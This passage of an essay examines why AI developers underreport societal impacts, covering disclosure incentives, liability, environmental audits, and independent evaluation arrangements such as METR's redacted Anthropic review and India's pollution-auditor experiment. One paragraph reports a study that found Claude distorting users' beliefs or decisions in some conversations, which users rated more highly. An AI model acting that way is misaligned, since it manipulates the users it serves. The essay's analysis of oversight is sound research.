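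The developer tests in-house if it can choose freely between no study, a private in-house study and an independent study that is certain to be published. If a new law requires it to publish whatever its staff find, the value of the in-house study falls to −2.7 and the developer chooses no study, which is a simple example of the problem Polinsky and Shavell describe.

The last row suggests that the developer doesn't object to outside evaluators themselves, since an independent study is its best option if it can suppress a bad result on the same terms as an in-house one. But that row assumes buyers still value a good independent report at 5, and they might not if they knew that the developer suppresses bad ones.

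A government could also penalise a developer that has no independent report. To change the developer's choice, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5, the difference between 0.5 and −2. If the law also halved the loss from a published bad finding, for example by limiting how plaintiffs can use it, the independent study would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 − 1, or 0. Any penalty above 0.5 would then be enough, but people harmed by the fault may recover less.

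The result depends heavily on how confident the developer is of a good finding. If the chance of a bad finding is below 0.15, the developer does better with the independent study and guaranteed publication than with the private in-house study, even without any penalty. Developers who volunteer for outside scrutiny are therefore likely to be those who expect to do well, so their results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

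Uninvited evaluators change the developer's best choice only if they are very likely to find the fault. If outsiders may discover it whether or not the developer has studied it, and their chance of success replaces the 0.2 chance of a leak, the in-house study remains the better choice until that chance passes about 0.83. The threat of exposure lowers the value of every kind of silence, but an independent study with guaranteed publication makes exposure certain.

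### What people who build and test models say

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why developers report so little on societal impacts. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States.

One company employee who works on model design said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". In the worked example, those motives correspond to the gain from a good result and the penalty for having no report. Another company employee said that firms evaluate partly to comply with rules and partly to learn how much risk they are taking on.

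Concern about reputation seems to encourage reporting in some cases and discourage it in others. A university researcher told the team that businesses worry about embarrassment and so concentrate on toxic output, which already has a place in corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance do not. That would explain why developers report on sensitive content more often than on anything else. Business customers ask about it, so developers who stay silent lose money, which fits Grossman's argument. This frequent reporting also complicates the conclusion of Reuel and colleagues that reporting is weak wherever a bad finding could damage a company's reputation, since toxic output may be the most embarrassing failure of all.

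Two interviewees brought up politics. The model designer said the company downplays bias "given the current political climate". An employee at another company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing on it for fear of looking bad. These explanations don't fit the timing of the long decline well, because most of the fall in both kinds of reporting had happened by 2024, and bias scores rose in the summer of 2025, just before the interviews.

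Others described practical obstacles. One company evaluator said that most categories lack meaningful tests and that designing new ones takes an enormous amount of time. An interviewee at a non-profit cited a shortage of research staff. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and for data and moderation labour, but not for environmental cost, because developers used to report it regularly and so evidently know how. The explanation is only partly convincing for labour. Psychological harm to moderators is difficult to measure, but a developer can report how many people it or its contractors employed and what they earned without designing new tests.

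A shortage of money doesn't fully explain why some developers evaluate less. One interviewee guessed that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. But in the survey's regression, non-profit developers had about four times the odds that companies had of getting a higher score on environmental cost. They probably did worse than companies on disparate performance.

Ten interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is or which motive matters most. An employee has little reason to invent an admission that their employer downplays bias, and the team promised anonymity. However, the team recruited participants through its own contacts and their referrals. It showed them charts of the reporting trends and asked what might be causing them, so some of the answers are guesses about other companies. One of the researchers then chose which quotations to print.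 The participants worked on model design, evaluation and governance, whereas lawyers and executives would often be the ones deciding whether to withhold a finding.

### When a finding becomes evidence

A bad finding harms a company more if a court may see it. A dated internal report can show what the company knew and when, while a company that never ran the test has no report to hand over. This helps to explain why, as Bogen notes, company lawyers are reluctant to see bad results in writing. Polinsky and Shavell point to litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which failure to disclose a danger was at issue. They cite a 2006 newspaper report about documents showing that the device maker Guidant had considered warning doctors about hazards.

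Whether liability discourages testing depends on the rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure work equally well under this rule, because customers expect compensation and the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. The company also has a reason to investigate, since it can set a better price once it knows what claims to expect. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Companies in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so they have as much incentive to hide bad findings as they would without liability.

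Strict liability would be hard to extend to most societal impacts because it relies on compensation. A court can set damages for an injury from a faulty brake, but it would struggle to set them for a speaker of Singaporean English who got a wrong answer about a jacket, or for the effect of a million slightly demeaning stories.

The threat of a lawsuit over hidden bad news also has mixed effects. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies whose shareholders can sue them for failing to disclose unfavourable information. In the model, the threat leads companies to disclose less good news, presumably because investors who expect bad news to come out can treat silence as reassuring, so a company has less need to announce its successes. Marinovic and Varas nonetheless conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, especially where disclosure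 would give away trade secrets. For AI developers, this probably applies best to findings that would move a share price, and few findings about dialect or moderators' pay would.

There is little direct evidence that fear of litigation has stopped an AI developer from studying societal impacts. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers who report in good faith, but they base the recommendation on the pattern of reporting and on their interviews, not on records of cancelled studies.

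### Ordinary reasons to keep the work in-house

A developer with nothing to hide may still avoid outside evaluators, because some of the records they would need contain trade secrets or belong to someone else, such as a computing provider. A company rushing to release a model also may not wait for an outside evaluation, since even the lowest level of access that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes involves weeks of work, whereas an in-house team can test each version as it appears.

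User privacy is a stronger reason to refuse outside evaluation on some questions than on others. It is no reason to withhold a total for electricity use, but an evaluator may need to read private conversations to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Users did not expect a stranger to study those conversations, and a developer that shares them could cause the kind of harm an evaluation should detect.

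Developers can also reasonably doubt outsiders' methods. For example, swearing was uneven in the paired tweets that Harvey and colleagues checked. Reuel and colleagues warn that a badly designed evaluation can do harm, for example when an average score hides poor results for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. They add that heavier reporting requirements could most burden small developers and those in poorer countries.

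A developer that publishes nothing for these reasons looks the same to outsiders as one hiding bad news. Readers can sometimes tell the two apart by how much the developer withholds. Privacy justifies keeping conversations confidential, and competition may justify keeping training details secret, but neither prevents a developer from saying that it ran a study, what question it asked, and why it is withholding the data.

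### Why some developers go outside, and why few want to go first

The main attraction of an outside evaluator is credibility. Buyers have little reason to trust a developer's praise of its own product, and regulators have even less. Polinsky and Shavell make the large assumption that a firm's findings will be believed if a reputable independent body confirms them. Whether certifiers report accurately and without bias is one of three main theoretical questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers prove quality. In the worked example, an evaluator whom buyers suspect of flattering its client would benefit the developer little more than its own staff could.

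An outside study can also reveal faults early. People who speak a dialect or live in a country that the developer's staff don't know may notice a fault before the press reports it, while it is still cheap to fix. The example leaves out this benefit, which would raise the value of every kind of study. Openness may also help with recruitment, if researchers prefer to work for a company whose claims others can check. This is plausible but more speculative. The interviewers' list of possible incentives included good publicity, regulation, more staff and customer interest, but not recruitment.

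These benefits are smallest for the first developer to seek them. If one company publishes an independent finding that its chatbot fails speakers of a certain dialect 10% of the time, buyers have no other figure to compare it with. Its competitors may fail 20% of the time, but only the company that published will appear in the headlines. It may even be blamed for the whole industry's faults, since language models often share them. De Timmerman and Demeester, for example, found that every model they tested wrote less African American English than human speakers did. Competitors also learn from the first company's method without paying for it. Polinsky and Shavell set aside these effects between firms by assuming that each firm sells a different product, so that one firm's findings reveal nothing about another's.

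How much a developer loses by not publishing an independent report depends on how many of its competitors publish one. Suppose that in the worked example buyers start to distrust any developer without such a report, and that the developer loses 1 from this distrust while few competitors publish and 3 once most do. While few publish, an in-house study is worth −0.5 and an independent one −2, so the developer keeps its testing private. Once most publish, the in-house study is worth −2.5 and the independent one, still worth −2, is the better choice. An industry can therefore remain silent even if every company in it would publish once the others did.

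The industry is still closer to the first case. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that developers have not settled on shared norms for transparency and describe "systemic opacity" in key areas. A developer with a very good product, or with customers who insist on proof, may still find it worthwhile to publish first. For others, publishing together would be less risky, since no company would be the only one with a bad result. One non-profit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that developers cannot solve these problems in-house and need agreed standards, and that what is missing is legislation. A doctoral student they interviewed also wanted governments to work with technical experts, but preferably not ones employed by the companies, because they might shape the rules to suit their employers.

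## Who controls the question, the data and the publication

In the worked example, a developer either guaranteed that an independent study would be published or kept the right to suppress it. Real agreements mostly fall between these two. A developer may let outsiders publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence, or release a lot of data on a question it chose. To judge a study's independence, a reader needs to know who chose the question, who held the data, who could delay or change the report, and who published it.

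### What a prompt costs the environment

Mistral's release documents contained nothing on environmental impact when Reuel and colleagues scored them. In July 2025, however, the company published a life-cycle analysis of its model Large 2, covering environmental effects from hardware manufacture to the model's use. The consultancy Carbone 4 reports in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) that it did the analysis for Mistral with support from ADEME, the French state agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, audited the result.

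According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), by January 2025 the model had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and used up scarce materials equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony, the metal analysts use as a common unit. Each 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot added 1.14 grams of emissions, 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of materials, excluding the user's device.

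Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Mistral had merged training and use into one figure. Mistral calls the 20,400 tonnes the footprint of training, but the total also covers 18 months of use. A rough upper limit on the share from use can be calculated from Mistral's other figures. If each answer used 0.16 milligrams of materials, about 4.1 billion answers would account for all 660 kilograms, so there can hardly have been more answers than that. At 1.14 grams of emissions per answer, they would have emitted about 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the total. If Mistral's averages held for the whole period, answering users caused less than a quarter of the emissions, but the true share could be anything below that.

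Outsiders did and checked the calculations for Mistral's environmental audit, but Mistral decided how much of the results to release. It lists the ratio of use to total impact among three indicators it considers very important, yet proposes that companies treat this ratio as internal and make disclosure optional. In the Ars Technica article *Mistral's new "environmental audit" shows how much AI is hurting the planet*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni complained that Mistral had left out its total energy use and details of its method.

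Google staff measured the electricity and water used by the company's Gemini assistant and published the results in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). They put the median text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure is more complete than a measurement of the AI chips alone because it also covers their host machines, idle capacity and data centre overhead. It excludes training and the user's device.

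On these numbers, an answer from Mistral uses about 170 times as much water as one from Google. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the companies counted. Mistral fixed the length of the answer and included upstream effects, such as those of making servers. Google counted the water its data centres consume. Shaolei Ren, who studies data centres' water use at the University of California, Riverside, criticised Google for leaving out the water that power stations use to generate the data centres' electricity.

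The carbon figures differ for the same reason as Meta's two totals for Llama 4. Mistral counted the emissions of the grids it used, while Google lowered its figure to 0.03 grams per prompt to account for the clean energy it bought. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a prompt using 0.24 watt-hours would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions, three times as much.

Multiplying the median of 0.24 by the number of prompts also wouldn't reliably give Google's total consumption, because some prompts may use far more energy. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper on misleading efficiency claims, points out that Google reports getting over six times as much computing from a unit of electricity as five years earlier, although its data centres' total consumption rose by 27% in 2024. Both figures can be correct, so a company that chooses its own question can report the fall in energy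 used per unit of computing rather than the rise in total consumption.

Still, outsiders without company data have produced worse estimates. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a way for businesses to account for emissions from the AI they buy, cites a 2021 study that used Google's own values for hardware and electricity and got training emissions 88 times lower than an earlier estimate. The 2026 paper calls the shortage of data from the companies that run the infrastructure the largest constraint on accurate accounting. Google's figure is better than guesswork for the environmental impact of one typical prompt, and Mistral's is more useful for the impact of a whole model.

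### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a university research centre. In the first, the team used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The second was a 28-day randomised controlled trial with close to 1,000 participants.

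*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT team's trial, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

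The last result is the most worrying but also the weakest evidence of causation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk to ChatGPT more. Because every participant used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

OpenAI's staff and the MIT researchers wrote the papers together, and a university-style ethics board approved the trial. Another university could recruit 1,000 people and repeat the trial, but not the analysis of 3 million conversations, because only OpenAI has them.

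Developers have had more control over later work on the subject. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The company designed the categories, ran the classifier and chose what to release. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or decisions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem had grown over time, and users rated the affected conversations more highly than others. Neither company was obliged to publish these unflattering figures. Developers evidently do release bad news at times, but outsiders cannot check the rates.

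### Usage data and the economy

Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied how people use their chatbots for work, and differ mainly in what they let others reuse. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues), which matched over 4 million conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations. The team classed 57% of the use as helping a person with a task and 43% as doing the task outright.

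Anthropic also posts the data behind the Index, as totals for each task. An economist can combine these with wage or employment figures to study questions that Anthropic didn't. But the economist can't see the conversations or sort them into different categories, so any errors Claude made in the original sorting carry over into every later analysis. A January 2026 edition added estimates of how complex the tasks were and how often Claude succeeded at them.

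*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and a Harvard professor, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. The team published the instructions its software used to sort the messages and tested those instructions on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Others can therefore reuse OpenAI's method on their own data, whereas Anthropic offers data it has already sorted.

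Both projects supply material for a society-level evaluation, but neither is one. A count of how often people use a chatbot to draft contracts doesn't show whether law firms have hired fewer juniors. To find that out, a researcher would have to link use to employers' decisions, and a company that sells the chatbot might not welcome the answer.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the paper appeared. In December, WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people familiar with the matter made the claim anonymously and said the reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team,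 including Cunningham's. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that some of the people who spoke to WIRED thought the company preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In a statement reproduced in Briefly, another digest of the story, the company described the team's work as rigorous analysis of how AI is shaping the economy, including where benefits are emerging and where disruption might occur. An internal memo contained a different argument. Its writer said OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was expected to take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions".

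That argument has some merit, since a company that announces mass job losses and offers no response has done only part of its duty. But if companies must have solutions before they publish findings, the worst findings will be delayed longest. An economist who forecasts that a model will displace call-centre workers can't supply a remedy with the paper, and governments need the forecast to design one.

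The dispute had a precedent in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, left and complained that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits on publishing. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The move could be ordinary reorganisation, or it could bring the research closer to the company's commercial interests.

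The evidence for suppression is mostly anonymous accounts from people who had fallen out with their employer or knew others who had. They describe a reluctance to publish, which is harder to prove than a blocked paper. But the accounts are consistent with one another and with Brundage's complaint a year earlier, and in its answer OpenAI didn't say whether it had held anything back. Because the economists were employees, they had no contract that would have let them publish over the company's objection.

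### Meta's election studies and "independence by permission"

Outside researchers can get such a right, as they did in Meta's studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Seventeen academics worked with Meta's staff. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Their leaders had the final say over what the papers reported, and Meta agreed in advance not to block any paper because of its findings. The teams also pre-registered their studies, depositing their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results.

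In one trial, the researchers replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Meta had said results might appear in summer 2021, but *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

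Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from the start and reported on it in *Science* in *Independence by Permission* (2023). He judged the research rigorous and ethical but thought the project was a poor model for the future. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew how the company's systems worked. The academics could request only what they knew existed, and the company had little reason to tell them about the rest. This problem can arise even if everyone behaves honestly.

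A later criticism supports his view. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued, also in *Science*, that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during the feed trial. They estimated that the share of misinformation in the news users saw fell by roughly a quarter. The trial had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was showing less misinformation than usual. The original paper had warned that its results might not apply to other periods, and the press had covered the emergency measures at the time. But readers who took the trial as a test of Facebook's ordinary algorithm were probably misled. Pre-registration could not prevent this, because the plan covered the researchers' choices but not the company's.

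### What METR could say about Anthropic

The clearest recent case of an outside evaluator with wide access but limited freedom to publish is a safety study. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This subject is not one of the seven dimensions, and the agreement did not cover bias, wellbeing or jobs, but its terms could also apply to a study of any of them.

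Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a conclusion depended heavily on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed, so METR listed in a table what kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.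 The kinds it could not discuss included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

METR was able to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It could also show one line of evidence, an index of many test scores that had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, and readers have to take that judgement almost entirely on trust.

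METR could also contradict Anthropic, its host. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in the private version, which METR read, the company was less sure and considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had not seen the private version could not have known that the public one sounded more certain than the company was.

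Opinions differ on whether the arrangement was worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the opposing case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that it is premature to speak of auditors "verifying" companies' claims, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She considers one expert's opinion a poor substitute for the facts when other experts may reasonably interpret them differently. Her argument also applies to most society-level evaluation, where methods are at least as unsettled.

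Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, has since asked for the full report, making his request in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, conceding that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic says it fears that competitors will learn from the material, but they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked.

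### The arrangements compared

| Study | Who set the question | Who held the data | Who could delay, withhold or edit | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's life-cycle analysis | Mistral, working with Carbone 4 and ADEME | Mistral | Mistral chose which results to release | Mistral |
| Google's energy per prompt | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Phang and colleagues on emotional use | OpenAI and MIT | OpenAI held the usage logs, and both teams worked on the trial | Both, as co-authors | Both |
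| Anthropic's Economic Index | Anthropic | Anthropic, which releases totals by task | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use | OpenAI's economists and a Harvard co-author | OpenAI | OpenAI, as the authors' employer | The authors, as a working paper |
| Meta's 2020 election studies | Academics and Meta's staff together | Meta | Academics had the last word, and Meta could not block findings | Scientific journals |
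| METR on Anthropic's research | METR, though Anthropic dropped one planned check | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact anything not already public | METR |

In every case the company held the raw data, and outsiders' involvement in a study was a poor guide to what readers could check. METR and the academics in Meta's project both controlled their conclusions, but the academics could publish their evidence and METR mostly couldn't. Mistral's consultants had outside auditors, unlike Google and Anthropic's Index, but they had no evident right to publish anything Mistral left out.

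### Terms that protect a finding

A developer and an evaluator can settle many of these problems in a contract before the work begins.

Pre-registration is the easiest protection. If the evaluator deposits its questions and planned analyses with a public registry, the developer can't quietly drop the ones that turn out badly. With a registered plan, Mistral would have had to explain why it split its impacts by type but not between training and use. The Meta trial shows that the plan should also require the company to record any change to the product during the study and let the evaluator report it. A plan should also make it visible when a company drops part of the work. Midway through METR's assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The public knows this only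 because METR was free to mention it.

A fixed publication date prevents a company from suppressing a report by neither approving nor rejecting it. The Meta papers came out two years after the date first suggested. The project's size and peer review surely caused some of that delay, so a contract could set a date for a first report and leave the journal article for later. The companies' review needs a deadline too. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR sent each company a draft one week before publication to notify it, not to ask for approval.

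In that exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of the four companies could leave without announcement at any point before it approved the use of its private information. None did, but each could have left to avoid a bad result, and if a fifth company had left, readers would not have known. A date alone would not fix this, but a contract can allow a company to leave and still let the evaluator say that it left.

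The third term limits the company's review to confidential facts, so much depends on how the contract defines them. Anthropic's right covered all non-public information, which includes nearly everything of interest in a study of a company's internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives narrower grounds for secrecy: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A contract could list such categories and give the company no say over anything else, including the evaluator's opinions. The list would be short for many societal impacts. For example, a competitor could make little use of the finding that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier, though the users' conversations need strict protection whoever does the study.

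Someone also has to settle disagreements about what belongs on the list. If the company decides, its narrow right can widen in practice. The parties could name a referee in advance, or lodge the full report with a regulator or parliamentary committee on the terms Byrne proposed, so that at least one body with no stake in the company could compare it with the published version.

Disclosure of redactions matters most when the other protections fail, and some disclosures are more informative than others. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material METR had removed, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions, so readers can give those cuts little weight. In the exercise with four companies, METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, which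 it acknowledges was a subjective call. In the Anthropic assessment, it told readers that most of the best evidence was missing, which is a reason to hold the conclusion less firmly than METR does. The most useful disclosure would mark every cut where it occurs and state what kind of information was removed.

A contract can't remove the evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR admits that it needed good relations with the companies, that this affected how hard it pushed against redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor might cut such claims anyway, so an evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill has to judge each time whether it is cutting a claim for accuracy and relevance or to avoid offending the company. Readers can't learn the reason from the contract's publication terms.

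## How outside evaluators are chosen and paid

METR took no fee from Anthropic but still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. An evaluator that a developer picks and pays has a stronger reason, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that this conflict of interest can arise when a developer pays evaluators a fee or buys other services from them.

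### How an honest evaluator can become lenient

Suppose a developer hires a consultancy to test how its chatbot treats speakers of different dialects. The developer asks for tests in African American English but not Singaporean English, and the consultancy agrees because it wants the contract. It finds that the chatbot fails twice as often on dialect prompts and calls this "an opportunity for improvement". The developer declines to share its usage logs, which the consultancy mentions only in an appendix, since a complaint on the first page might mean less access next time. Every sentence in the report is true, and the consultants may believe it is fair.

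An evaluator that also sells advice to its client has more to lose if the client leaves. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A consultancy that tests chatbots for bias and also sells repairs would have a similar interest in keeping its client, and might later have to judge its own repairs. Its staff may also have personal ties to AI companies, since some people with the right skills hold shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell, and others hope to work for an AI company in the future.

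A developer could get a lenient result from honest evaluators by choosing which one to hire. Suppose that evaluators' methods give failure rates for a chatbot that are anywhere from 5 percentage points too low to 5 too high, with every error equally likely, and that the developer can tell from past reports which evaluators are more lenient. An evaluator chosen at random would report the right rate on average. The more lenient of two would report a rate 1.7 points too low on average, and the most lenient of five, 3.3 points too low. A code of ethics would not correct this, because nobody would have broken it, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator.

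### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much choice and payment matter comes from factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit, for which an outside auditor measures their emissions three times a year. Under the rules, auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the plants chose and paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

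Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

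Back-checks at plants under the old rules showed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles and put 73% just below it, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared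 with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations when the top 0.5% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

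The team tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the team didn't randomise them separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

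### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the evaluator measures, so a body other than the developer could use both when commissioning a test of bias or a study of moderators' pay. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the evaluation, or evaluators would run whatever test they already had.

The main obstacle to random assignment is a shortage of evaluators. In the first year of the experiment, 42 auditing firms worked in the two regions, but AI has far fewer outside evaluators with comparable experience. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the most capable models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) discusses the difficulty of finding enough qualified auditors for its plans.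 If only three organisations can do a job, a random draw still prevents the developer from choosing the most lenient, but each organisation knows it will soon be assigned the same client again.

An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex businesses for more than a year. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period so that they don't become dependent on one company. An assignment of several years that the developer can neither end early nor renew would satisfy both proposals.

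Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and standard procedures. Measuring electricity use is the closest equivalent in AI. A second team could also repeat a dialect test if the developer preserved the version of the chatbot the first team tested. Otherwise, a software update could look like the evaluator's mistake. Two competent teams studying effects on loneliness or jobs may reach different answers without either making an error. A bonus for matching the other team's answer would then reward evaluators for using the same method, even if it missed something important. A back-check of these studies could instead establish whether the evaluator followed its registered plan and whether its data support its conclusions.

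Many auditors in Gujarat invented their readings, and the experiment corrected this. Plants couldn't have an inconvenient pollutant left out, because the law fixed the list. AI evaluators with a reputation to protect are more likely to accept a narrow question or soften their wording than to invent results, and repeating their measurements would not reveal this. Whoever assigns AI evaluators should therefore also set the question. Even accurate findings will change little unless someone acts on them. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator might have closed them, whereas a developer whose chatbot fails speakers of a dialect often risks only bad publicity.

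### Who pays for evaluations now

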